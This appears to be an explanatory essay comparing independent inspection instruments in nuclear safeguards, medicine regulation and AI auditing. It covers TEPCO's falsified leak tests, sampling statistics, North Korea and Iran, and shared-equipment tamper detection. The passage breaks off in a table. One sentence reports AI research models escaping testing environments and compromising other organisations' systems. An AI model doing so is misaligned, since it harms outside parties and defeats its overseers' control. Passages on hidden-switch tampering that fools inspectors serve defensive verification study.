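# Independent inspection instruments: how nuclear, pharmaceutical and AI inspectors verify without the inspected party's tools

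## What makes an inspection instrument independent

An inspection is an outsider's check on what a state, company or other body claims about itself. A state declares how much uranium it holds, a manufacturer declares what its tablets contain, and an AI company declares that its system will refuse to help build a weapon. To test such a claim, the inspector has to measure something with a tool that somebody owns, makes and maintains. To avoid relying on the inspected party for that tool, nuclear inspectors carry their own detectors, and medicines regulators send samples to laboratories outside the manufacturer's control. Outside inspection of AI companies is much newer, and its inspectors depend heavily on what the companies give them.

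An inspector who relies on the inspected party's instrument also relies on that party's honesty and care, which are what the inspector came to test. For example, a factory that handles radioactive material may have promised to keep the radiation in a workshop below a limit, and the inspector may check this by reading a wall dial that the factory bought, installed and services. If the inspector brings a Geiger counter instead, the reading may still be wrong, since counters break and inspectors make mistakes, but the factory can no longer falsify it by adjusting the dial.

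An independent instrument is a measuring tool whose reading the inspected party (the state, manufacturer or AI company whose claims the inspector is verifying) cannot alter without the inspector noticing. This definition covers only the tool, but the value of a finding also depends on many other things.

### What a Geiger counter can and cannot show

A Geiger counter has two main parts, a sealed tube of gas and a display. Radiation that enters the tube knocks an electron off a gas atom. A wire down the middle of the tube attracts the electron, which knocks more electrons off other atoms on its way, and the resulting current runs through the wire to the display. The display usually shows counts per minute, and a loudspeaker may click at each count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's explainer *What is a Geiger Counter?* says the reading almost never falls to zero, because soil, granite,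 food, the sun and other people all give off some radiation. This natural background is typically 5 to 60 counts per minute or more, and it varies with the weather, the altitude and the ventilation of the room.

The counter detects radiation but cannot identify its source, type or energy, so a click from a granite wall sounds the same as a click from plutonium. To identify the isotope (the particular variety of an element, such as uranium-235), an inspector needs a device that sorts radiation by energy, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Detecting Radiation* lists as a separate class of instrument. The count also doesn't show how much material is present, because the same lump produces more clicks when the tube is larger or closer.

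Shielding also keeps the counter from detecting radiation. Plutonium emits alpha radiation, which cannot get through even a thin film of water, a layer of clothing or the cover of the probe, according to ORISE's *Guidance for Radiation Accident Management*, a manual from a US institute that trains people for radiation emergencies. So an inspector can use the counter only to check whether there is more radiation at a given spot than expected.

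### The measurement chain

An inspector's finding about an object depends on five things: the sample, the instrument, the reference standard, the record and the interpretation. A party that controls any one of them may be able to falsify the finding, even when the other four are sound.

The sample is the object, or the part of it, that the inspector measures. In 1991 and 1992 Japanese government inspectors tested the containment vessel of the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, the shell meant to hold in radioactive gas after an accident. Such a test fills the vessel with air and tracks how fast the air leaks out. Staff of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, knew that the vessel leaked too much, and they pumped in extra air while the inspectors measured. Modern Power Systems' *Tepco manipulated test results* gives the reported real leak as 2 per cent a day, against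 a permitted maximum of 0.45 per cent and a measured value of 0.12 per cent. On those figures, the extra air hid more than nine-tenths of the leak. Five outside lawyers investigated the case in 2002, and TEPCO's *Interim Findings of the Investigation Team* records that in the 1992 test a stopper board also blocked the pipe beyond a leaking valve. Neither method required tampering with a gauge, so the gauges may well have given accurate readings of a doctored vessel.

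The inspector can also examine the wrong object. In 1988 workers at another TEPCO plant broke a drive unit for a reactor control rod, and the company fitted a spare without telling the state. It then had the manufacturer, Hitachi, make another unit with the same production number as the spare, according to Japan Press' *TEPCO disguised N-plant parts to evade state inspection* (2007). A check of the spares by number would have found none missing.

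The most familiar way to rig an inspection is to tamper with the instrument. If a factory owns the wall dial, it can set the dial to read a fifth too low, so that a workshop at 110 per cent of the limit reads 88 per cent and passes. In a large plant, an inspector who follows a test from the control room depends on whole panels of the plant's lamps and meters. Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants* reported that TEPCO faked test operations at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 1992, when an emergency cooling pump failed during a government inspection.

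A reference standard is a material or object with a known value, against which the inspector calibrates the instrument. Radiation meters that show a dose rate are accurate only for the type and energy of radiation they were calibrated for, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that they need regular recalibration. An inspector might bring a working meter but borrow the factory's calibration source. If the source is labelled 100 units but its true strength is 200, the inspector will adjust the meter to show 100, and it will then show half the true value of whatever it measures. A workshop at 160 per cent of the limit would read as 80 per cent and appear to be within the limit.

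The reading then has to reach the regulator intact. An accurate meter doesn't help if it shows 180 and a factory clerk types 18 into the log. Dawn reported that TEPCO eventually told its ministry it had found that technical data was falsified on nearly 200 occasions at three nuclear plants between 1977 and 2002.

Inspectors usually interpret a reading by comparing it with a threshold. ORISE advises that an area generally counts as contaminated when it registers more than twice the background level measured beforehand. A reading of 80 counts a minute therefore means contamination if the background is 30, but not if it is 45. Both backgrounds are plausible, so whoever chooses where and when to measure the background can strongly influence the result. The US Environmental Protection Agency has its own baseline, drawn from 40 years of measurements by RadNet, its national monitoring network. After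 the Fukushima accident of March 2011, the agency compared new measurements with that baseline and found traces of radiation from Japan 100,000 times weaker than the natural background, far too little for any Geiger counter to detect.

An inspector who carries the instrument has secured only one of the five things its independence depends on. The factory may still choose the workshop, lend the calibration source, keep the log and supply the background figure.

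### What an AI model is, for an inspector

The same chain applies when the object is an AI model. A model is a very large mathematical function stored on computers. Its developers shape its behaviour through training rather than by writing rules. They start with a structure that contains billions of adjustable numbers, and the training process changes those numbers in small steps until the output comes close to what the developers want. The final numbers, called the model weights, determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

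Inference is the process of running a trained model to produce an answer. In a language model, the computer converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation without changing the weights until the answer is complete.

Companies usually keep the weights of their strongest models secret. Outsiders reach such a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets them send requests to the company's computers. Those computers run the model and send back the answer. The company can add its own instructions, filter the answer or pass the request to a different model, and the outsider receives only the text that comes back. An inspector who tests a model this way is in some ways closer to the person reading the wall dial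 than to the one with the Geiger counter, even if every question is the inspector's own.

### Independence of the inspector, of access and of the instrument

People who call an inspection independent may mean that the inspector has no obligations to the inspected party, that the inspector decides what to examine, or that the inspected party has no access to the measuring tool. An inspection can have any one of these features without the other two.

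Money is the best-studied threat to the inspector's own independence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year field experiment on this system. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the government standard for particulate matter (fine dust and soot in the air), when the true share was 59 per cent. The false values tended to sit just below the standard. Poor equipment is unlikely to explain this, since its errors would have fallen in both directions. When the experimenters changed the market so that auditors had a reason to be accurate, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants cut their emissions. Under the old terms, even an auditor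 with an excellent sampler that no plant could tamper with could still have reported a false number that suited the plant.

From January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A company that commissions its own auditor is in much the same position as the plants in Gujarat. Publishing summaries may make it riskier to fabricate findings outright, but the company still picks the auditor.

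Career prospects can also weaken an inspector's independence, even when the inspected party pays no fee. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its counterpart for chemical weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Uppsala University (2026). AI companies would probably like to hire the people who inspect them, and an inspector who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Critics also look for loyalties unrelated to the inspected party. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes attacks on some AI evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put much money and effort into AI safety.

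Independence of access depends on who decides what the inspector sees. Nuclear inspectors measure material at sites that states have declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that a detector can't help them find a secret site until they know roughly where to take it, and that for this they rely on their own limited information and voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. Their tools are independent, but their access is only partly so. Access is even less independent in AI. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their intended testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* credits the labs for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified the incidents.

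Wide access does not make up for a compromised inspector. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). She worries that evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess will come to see things as the staff do.

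The lawyers who investigated TEPCO's leak tests came from outside the company, but they did not gather all the evidence themselves. For the first Fukushima reactor, they visited the site, demanded documents and questioned those involved. For more than 200 other leak tests, they reviewed survey reports that TEPCO had submitted and findings they had requested from the plant manufacturer. They found no fraud in those tests. That may be correct, but the lawyers' independence adds little support because the evidence came from parties who had something to lose.

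### Two readings of the principle

The idea that an inspector should not rely on the inspected party's tools can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, someone outside the regulated system must build the instrument, while on the weak reading anyone may build it if outsiders can check it thoroughly.

The first reason for the strong reading is that whoever designs a test decides what it can find. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that the companies that create and sell AI play a key role in designing and promoting its evaluations, and that these evaluations serve as marketing, as a governance tool and as evidence for or against regulation. A designer with those interests can avoid an unwelcome finding without falsifying anything, by leaving out the question that would produce it. Checking that the test works as described will not reveal the omission.

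On the weak reading, an instrument is independent if it is open to outside scrutiny, so a company's own tool could qualify. Even an honest outsider can build a bad instrument, and people discover this by examining it. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, argued in its founding letter that tools for auditing AI should be openly validated, responsive to public feedback and accessible to third-party evaluators, so that many experts can find the faults and improve the tools.

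Nuclear practice is hard to classify under either the strong or the weak reading of independence. According to a late-1990s article in Nuclear Engineering International, IAEA inspectors made independent measurements with equipment from member states' support programmes or the open market, because the agency had no research and development resources of its own. The agency tested and approved the equipment. One portable radiation analyser came entirely from the German programme, and the agency also inspects Germany. The analyser is an outsider's tool in a Brazilian plant, but whether it meets the strong reading in a German plant depends on whether the regulated system is taken to be the plant, its operator or the whole state. The weak reading avoids that question but leaves open whether the agency's tests would have caught a deliberately planted fault.

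## Measuring nuclear material with the inspector's own equipment

Nearly every country has joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Those that joined without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nobody is diverting civilian nuclear material to make bombs. Each of these states signs an agreement that sets out what inspectors may do, based on the IAEA's template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

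Under paragraph 7 of the template, each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies them, partly through "independent measurements and observations". Paragraph 74 lets inspectors examine the plant's records, measure any nuclear material the agreement covers, and check that the plant's own instruments work and are correctly calibrated. Under paragraph 75 they can watch the operator take samples, obtain duplicates, arrange for calibration against appropriate standards, and arrange to use the agency's own equipment. The state must agree separately before the agency can install equipment and leave it in the plant.

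The same document limits these rights. A state can reject individual inspectors. On routine inspections, inspectors may visit only the points in the plant that the state and the agency have agreed on. The agency usually gives 24 hours' or a week's notice of these inspections, but it may make some unannounced. Routine inspections of a reactor may take at most a sixth of one inspector's working year. Inspectors may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff, so an inspector who wants to measure the drum at the bottom of a stack has to ask the operator to move the others.

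### Checking the books

An inspection usually starts with the records. Suppose a plant began the year with 500 kg of uranium, received 200 kg and shipped out 150 kg. It should now hold 550 kg. If the operator's stocktake finds only 547 kg, the IAEA calls the 3 kg difference "material unaccounted for". Inspectors compare the plant's records with the reports the state has sent to the IAEA, and the plant's figures for each shipment with those of the plant that sent or received it.

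A small gap doesn't prove theft, because plants that process powders and liquids lose some material in pipes and filters, and every measurement has some error. A state could exploit this by removing a little material, recording the lower stock accurately, and hoping the agency will blame measurement error.

The state could also remove material and leave the books unchanged. The plant would go on reporting 550 kg and its accounts would still balance, so comparing records with other records would not expose the removal. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2002) describes only one way to detect it, which is for the inspector to measure the containers and compare the result with what the operator declared.

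### Choosing what to measure

A storeroom may hold too many containers for inspectors to measure each one carefully. They therefore sort similar containers into groups and pick some at random from each group. The IAEA glossary gives a basic formula for how many to pick:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of containers to measure and N is the number in the group. β is the risk the inspector accepts of missing a theft, and d is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to get the amount the inspector wants to be able to detect.

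For example, suppose an operator declares 100 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, and the inspector wants a 90 per cent chance of noticing if 8 kg is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg as a "significant quantity" of plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, the equivalent is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, according to Bunn in *International Safeguards*. A thief would have to empty four containers to get 8 kg of plutonium, so d is 4. The 90 per cent target makes β 0.1. The formula gives 43.8, so the inspector should measure 44 containers.

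The formula follows from simple odds. If the inspector picks 44 containers out of 100, each empty one has a 56 per cent chance of being left out. The chance that all four empty containers are left out is roughly 0.56 to the fourth power, or just under 10 per cent. To raise the chance of detection from 90 to 99 per cent, the inspector would have to measure 69 containers instead of 44.

This assumes that the operator can't predict which containers the inspector will open. An operator who knows those 44 containers in advance can empty four of the others, and the chance of detection falls from 90 per cent to zero. The operator must also be unable to replace empty containers with full ones during the inspection, which is one reason inspectors use seals and cameras.

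A thief could also take 8 kg by removing 1 kg from each of eight containers. The inspector then needs to measure only 25 containers for the same 90 per cent chance of picking a short one, but the instrument has to distinguish a half-full container from a full one. If the thief takes 80 g from every container, any sample will include a short one, but the instrument has to detect a shortfall of 4 per cent. The IAEA calls these three kinds of shortfall gross, partial and bias defects, and it divides the sample among measurement methods suited to each. Inspectors can use a quick, crude method on many containers and a slow, accurate one on a few.

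### Measuring on site

Inspectors count the containers, compare their labels with the list, and weigh some of them. This catches missing containers and ones that are obviously too light. But a scale can't distinguish uranium from lead, so a thief could refill a drum with something equally heavy.

Inspectors use a gamma-ray spectrometer to find out what is in the drum. Many radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and the spectrometer sorts the rays by energy, which a Geiger counter cannot do. For uranium, inspectors mainly need to know how enriched it is. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium with less than 5 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. A fairly simple sodium iodide detector is normally good enough to measure enrichment. Plutonium emits many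 gamma rays with similar energies, and separating them requires a detector with higher energy resolution, typically a germanium one cooled with liquid nitrogen.

Uranium absorbs most of its own gamma rays, so the spectrometer detects only those from the outer layer. A solid block of enriched uranium can therefore give much the same reading as a thin shell of it around a worthless core.

Neutrons pass through heavy metal much more easily than gamma rays do, and inspectors count them to estimate how much material a container holds. A neutron coincidence counter surrounds the container with detectors. A splitting nucleus usually releases several neutrons at almost the same instant, while neutrons from most other sources arrive at random times. The counter picks out neutrons that arrive close together and uses them to estimate the amount of the isotope that is splitting.

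In plutonium, most of these neutrons come from one isotope, plutonium-240, so the inspector also has to know what share of the plutonium it makes up. Suppose the counter indicates 120 g of plutonium-240. The container holds 2 kg of plutonium if that isotope makes up 6 per cent of it, but only 1 kg if it makes up 12 per cent. An inspector who took the percentage from the operator's label could therefore overestimate the contents by a factor of two, even with a perfect neutron counter. Inspectors can instead measure the percentage themselves with a gamma-ray spectrometer.

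Uranium releases very few neutrons on its own, so inspectors use a counter with a built-in neutron source, which makes some of the uranium-235 split, and count the neutrons that result. In large or impure samples, neutrons from one splitting nucleus can split others and inflate the count. Inspectors can correct for this with more elaborate counters that also record groups of three neutrons.

Used reactor fuel is too radioactive to handle and usually sits in deep pools of water. Fast electrons from the fuel make the water glow blue, an effect called Cerenkov radiation. Inspectors stand at the edge of the pool or on a bridge above it and look straight down at the fuel through a device that amplifies the ultraviolet part of the glow. The IAEA says such a device can distinguish used fuel from non-fuel items. It classes this as a qualitative check, since inspectors can't measure the fuel's plutonium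 content from the glow.

### Samples for the laboratory

The most accurate measurements come from destructive analysis, in which a laboratory uses up a small sample of the material to measure its chemical and isotopic composition. One of the main tools is the mass spectrometer, which turns atoms from the sample into electrically charged ions and sends them through a magnetic field. The field bends the paths of light ions more than those of heavy ones, so the isotopes separate and the instrument can measure how many ions there are of each. Some versions need less than a billionth of a gram.

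This kind of analysis can reveal the small shortfalls that portable instruments miss. Inspectors also calibrate many portable instruments on similar items whose contents a laboratory has already determined. However, an accurate analysis of a sample may still give the wrong answer for the whole container if the operator stirs a tank badly or the inspector takes powder only from the top of a drum. INFCIRC/153 addresses this by letting inspectors watch the operator take samples and check that the procedure produces representative ones.

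Inspectors also look for traces of material that the state hasn't declared. They wipe equipment, walls and other surfaces with very clean cloth, a method called swipe sampling. Nuclear work tends to release tiny particles that are difficult to remove completely from a building. A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across, which weighs about six trillionths of a gram.

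At this scale, particles from an inspector's sleeve could contaminate a sample and make an innocent plant look guilty. The IAEA therefore assembles its sampling kits in a clean laboratory, and inspectors normally work in pairs. One handles the cloth, while the other assists without touching it. They can also swipe their own hands to check whether they brought the particles with them. In hot cells, the shielded rooms where workers handle highly radioactive material by remote control, the plant's own operator instead collects and packs the swipes under the inspector's direction.

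At the laboratory, analysts can measure the whole cloth at once or look at individual particles. If a cloth holds 100,000 particles of natural uranium and ten equally large particles enriched to 90 per cent, the ten raise the average enrichment only from about 0.71 to 0.72 per cent. An analyst could easily overlook that increase, but would clearly see the high enrichment by measuring the ten particles individually. To find such particles, analysts can spread the dust on a special film and expose it to neutrons. The neutrons split uranium-235 and plutonium-239 nuclei, leaving tracks in the film that show which particles to examine.

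Swipes don't show how much material a plant handled, and a particle may have arrived on somebody's shoes or on second-hand equipment. Finding no particles doesn't prove that nothing happened, since the inspectors may have wiped the wrong surface.

The IAEA has its own laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria and also uses a network of approved laboratories in its member states. It sends out swipe samples under codes that conceal their country and plant of origin, so an analyst can't easily favour a friendly state or look harder for guilt in a hostile one. It can also send parts of the same sample, or similar samples, to several laboratories, so a laboratory that made a mistake or invented a result would probably disagree with the others. The network laboratories belong to governments, but to falsify a finding, several of them would have to make matching changes to samples whose origin they don't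 know.

### Comparing the inspector's figures with the operator's

After the measurements, the agency calculates the operator–inspector difference, which is the amount the operator declared minus the amount the inspector measured. Inspectors usually measure only a sample, so they estimate the difference for the whole group.

Suppose an operator declares 100 drums with 20 kg of uranium in each. The inspector measures ten of them and finds that they hold an average of 0.4 kg less than declared. The differences have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.3 kg. If the other drums are similar, the total shortfall is 100 × 0.4, or 40 kg.

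Random error could account for part of this. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so the error in the estimated total for the whole group is 100 × 0.3 ÷ √10, or about 9.5 kg. The estimated shortfall is more than four times as large. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that big, so the agency would have to investigate.

Suppose the inspector had borrowed the operator's scale, and the operator had set it to read 0.4 kg too high. A drum that held 19.6 kg would read 20 kg. The readings would still vary a little from drum to drum, but the average difference would be zero, and the inspector would see nothing wrong. Measuring all 100 drums wouldn't help, because every reading would contain the same error.

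These errors are called systematic, and they affect honest inspectors too. Suppose the inspector brings a scale but knows its calibration only to within 1 per cent, or 0.2 kg per drum. For 100 drums, that adds an uncertainty of 20 kg. Combining this with the random error gives a total uncertainty of about 22 kg, so the 40 kg shortfall is less than twice the uncertainty and could plausibly come from a calibration fault.

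| What the inspector does | Random error | Calibration error | Combined error | Shortfall divided by combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures 10 drums, calibration known to 1% | 9.5 kg | 20 kg | 22 kg | 1.8 |
| Measures all 100 drums, calibration known to 1% | 3 kg | 20 kg | 20 kg | 2.0 |
| Measures 10 drums, calibration known to 0.25% | 9.5 kg | 5 kg | 11 kg | 3.7 |

Measuring the other 90 drums hardly improves the result, while a better reference standard improves it a lot.

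### North Korea, 1992

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The following month, the country told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 g of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of plutonium and waste at the Yongbyon plant, along with swipe samples from the equipment.

Inspectors could estimate from the samples when the plutonium had been separated, because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After one year there are about five americium atoms for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, after two years about ten, and after three about sixteen. The samples pointed to several separation operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990,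 all the samples should have indicated roughly the same date.

The method can give a wrong result when the chemical separation leaves some americium behind or when a sample mixes plutonium of different ages. But the IAEA also found that the isotopic mix of the plutonium in the waste didn't match that of the plutonium North Korea had presented as the product. The two should have matched if they came from the same operation. North Korea offered innocent explanations, but the agency could not reconcile them with the measurements.

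The measurements gave the agency strong grounds to reject the declared history, but they couldn't establish how much plutonium was missing. Waste from the undeclared operations might have helped to determine the amount, and US satellite images pointed to two sites where North Korea seemed to have stored that waste. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection, which INFCIRC/153 allows when a state's information is inadequate. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. In April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council.

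According to the IAEA, Iraq's secret weapons programme and the later events in North Korea showed that inspectors also had to look for undeclared material and activities. Partly in response, the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. States can sign this extra agreement to give the agency more legal authority, including the authority to take environmental samples in places that ordinary inspections don't cover.

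### Iran from 2003

Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, has been in force since 15 May 1974. In 2003 inspectors took swipes at Natanz, where Iran was building a plant to enrich uranium with centrifuges (machines that separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed). Iran said it had not enriched any uranium, but the laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium on the swipes.

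Iran said the particles had come into the country on centrifuge parts bought abroad. This was consistent with the measurement, because inspectors could not tell from a particle where it had been enriched. But Iran had also given the agency reason for suspicion by delaying sampling for months at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, and renovating the building in the meantime. Inspectors still found enriched particles there. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop, though it said it had reached only a low level of enrichment.

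That admission explained some of the particles but not the highly enriched ones. To test the claim about imported parts, the IAEA took comparison samples from centrifuge components that Pakistan, the original source of much of the technology, provided in 2005. It concluded that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched particles came from.

The swipes in Iran had exposed a false statement about enrichment, but on their own they would have supported a more serious accusation that was probably mostly wrong. The samples in North Korea directly contradicted the declared history, but in Iran the agency could interpret the highly enriched particles only with help from a third country, which had no obligation to provide it.

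### When inspectors can't get in

Inspectors can't use any of this equipment if a state keeps them out. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and by November 2026 Iran had still not let the IAEA back into the facilities they hit. Before the attack, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the significant quantity. The agency's guidelines call for inspectors to verify such material every month, but they have not been able to check it since the bombing.

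Access to other sites has varied. In November 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had not affected (IAEA, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. An undated statement from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, describes a reporting period after the 2025 bombing in which the agency could not conduct any inspections in Iran. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting were at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Inspectors went there from 12 to 15 September. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, so an inspection there provides no information about the highly enriched stockpile.

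Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring can't go ahead while the US president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also complained about a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions permit. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

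The agency can't fully repair the gap in its knowledge by measuring the material later. Inspectors rely on "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that seals and cameras maintain between visits. If they return and find 440 kg of uranium, they will still have to establish that it is the same uranium, and if they find 400 kg, they will have to work out whether the rest was destroyed, buried or taken away, with more than a year of records missing. In another statement to the board, the EEAS said that the agency could not draw a safeguards conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had declared at several of its facilities.

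The agency knows even less about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

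## Using equipment that the inspected party supplies or handles

Inspectors can't always bring a detector into a plant and take it away afterwards. In highly automated plants, nuclear material moves through shielded areas that people rarely enter, so a detector has to sit inside the process line, among machinery that the operator's staff install and service. Separate equipment is also expensive. Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* that the IAEA has more plants to inspect but no matching increase in its budget. Tolk and Zendel (2009) write in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* that sharing the operator's equipment can also reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation, and that INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to make full use of a state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

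Nuclear weapons add the problem of secrecy. A detector good enough to identify a warhead can also reveal its design, so the warhead's owner will want to supply the detector or open it before the inspection. The owner also has to be sure that foreign electronics near a weapon won't cause an accident.

### Sharing a detector with the operator

"Joint-use equipment" is the IAEA's term for devices it shares with an operator, a state or a regional authority. Finch and colleagues consider a plant that seals used reactor fuel into canisters for permanent burial. Inspectors can no longer see the fuel once a canister is shut, and nobody will measure the fuel again once it is underground. The IAEA could follow the fuel through the plant using data from the plant's own cranes and vehicles on the mass and route of every load, instead of installing a second set of sensors.

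Tolk and Zendel set out the agency's conditions. Its deputy director general for safeguards must approve each arrangement, and specialists must look for ways to cheat the device in that setting. The device stays under seal, and the operator can't open it without an inspector present, even when it breaks down. Only the agency can approve and install software updates.

The agency should also hold back its readings until the operator has declared how much material there is. Suppose a container holds 20 kg of uranium, and the shared instrument shows 19.7 kg because of ordinary measurement error. An operator who sees that figure first can declare 19.7 kg and leave 0.3 kg undeclared, and the declaration will match the measurement.

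Operators and states often find these limits frustrating and ask why the agency doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that such trust would let operators and states alter the equipment or the data. The agency therefore plans for an adversary with the resources of a state, who knows everything about the device except its passwords and secret keys. This adversary can practise on a copy and make an exact counterfeit of the device's case if tampering damages it.

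Under the IAEA's 2022 glossary, the agency can't base an independent conclusion on data from a device if someone has compromised a part that is critical to the device's security. The agency may still check whether readings from untrusted equipment are consistent with its other information.

### Why both sides want the last look

The host (the party that owns the weapon or plant) and the inspector need different assurances about the same device. Certification is the host's check that the device is safe and doesn't store or transmit secrets. Authentication is the inspector's check that it works as intended and that nobody has tampered with it.

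Satisfying either the host or the inspector alone would be fairly easy. A host who built the device could be confident that it leaked nothing, but the inspector would have little reason to believe its readings. Alexander Glaser, who works on warhead verification, told Princeton University (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings can design one that "always gives you a green light when you want it to". If the inspector built the device and kept it locked, the host would have to worry that a hidden memory chip was storing secret information.

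Taking turns checking a detector doesn't let both the inspector and the host trust it, because whoever handles it last can tamper with it after the other side's check. Suppose the inspector tests the detector on Monday, the host examines it on Tuesday, and they measure a warhead together on Wednesday. The host can add a part on Tuesday that falsifies the result, and Monday's test will not reveal it. If the host examines it first and the inspector second, the inspector can add a part that records the warhead's secrets.

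New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, gave the host generous access to the inspectors' equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules. Inspectors who supplied their own neutron detectors had to send the equipment, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could partly take it apart during an eight-hour examination, with the inspector present, and kept it in a building the host controlled between uses. Inspectors then mainly checked that the detectors responded to a calibration source. The detectors did not have to do much, since inspectors used them primarily to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear.

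### Ways to expose tampering

An inspector can start by insisting on an open design. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, recommends that both sides be able to read all the source code, and that engineers design the device for authentication from the start. Geelhood (2001) adds that the parts should be simple and easy to examine, and that engineers should disable any hardware the device doesn't need. Because the device as built may not match the published design, Tolk also recommends buying parts anonymously where possible, so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to tamper with.

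Signing protects a reading on its way to the inspector. The device uses a secret key to calculate a code, called a signature, from each reading. The inspector's software checks that the two match, and the check fails if anyone has changed a digit. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States has built a system that copies the data from an operator's instrument, as close to the sensor as possible, and sends the inspector an authenticated version. However, a signature doesn't protect against anything that happens before the device calculates it, so a host who hides a radiation source beside the detector will produce a false reading with a valid signature.

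Tamper-indicating enclosures protect the sensor and its cables. They must show if somebody got in, but they don't have to keep the host out. The inspector has to examine their surfaces for damage, so Tolk and Zendel advise designers to keep the surface area small.

Inspectors can also test the device with their own radioactive sources. This exposes a detector that someone has set to read low, but not what Tolk calls a "hidden switch", which makes the device work correctly during tests and falsify its results in use.

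Vavrek and colleagues designed such an attack for a gamma-ray detector. Malicious code waits for the known time of the inspection and then counts about a tenth of the gamma rays twice. If the host has removed 10 per cent of a weapon's fissile material, the count falls to roughly 90 per cent of the expected value, and the double counting raises it to 99 per cent. The code replaces functions in a standard software library, so an inspector who compared only the main program with a trusted copy would find nothing wrong.

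Their countermeasure is to run the detector through a secret, random sequence of settings before the host handles it, and to repeat the sequence afterwards. If the two sets of results differ by more than chance would explain, someone has probably changed the device. In their demonstration, this exposed two kinds of tampering. But the first run must be done on an untampered device, so the method offers little protection against a fault that the host built in before the inspector received the device.

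### Choosing between identical units

Random choice makes tampering risky even when the host builds the equipment. Suppose the host supplies ten identical detectors, and the inspector picks one at random to use and another to take apart in a laboratory. If the host has altered one detector, the inspector has a 10 per cent chance of taking it apart and the same chance of using it. If the host has altered all ten, the laboratory is certain to receive an altered one.

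The host does best by altering five of the ten units. The probability that the inspector then uses an altered unit and takes apart a sound one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 per cent. The inspector can prevent this by taking apart eight units instead of one.

| Units the host altered | One taken apart: chance of catching it | One taken apart: chance that the cheat works | Eight taken apart: chance of catching it | Eight taken apart: chance that the cheat works |
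|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
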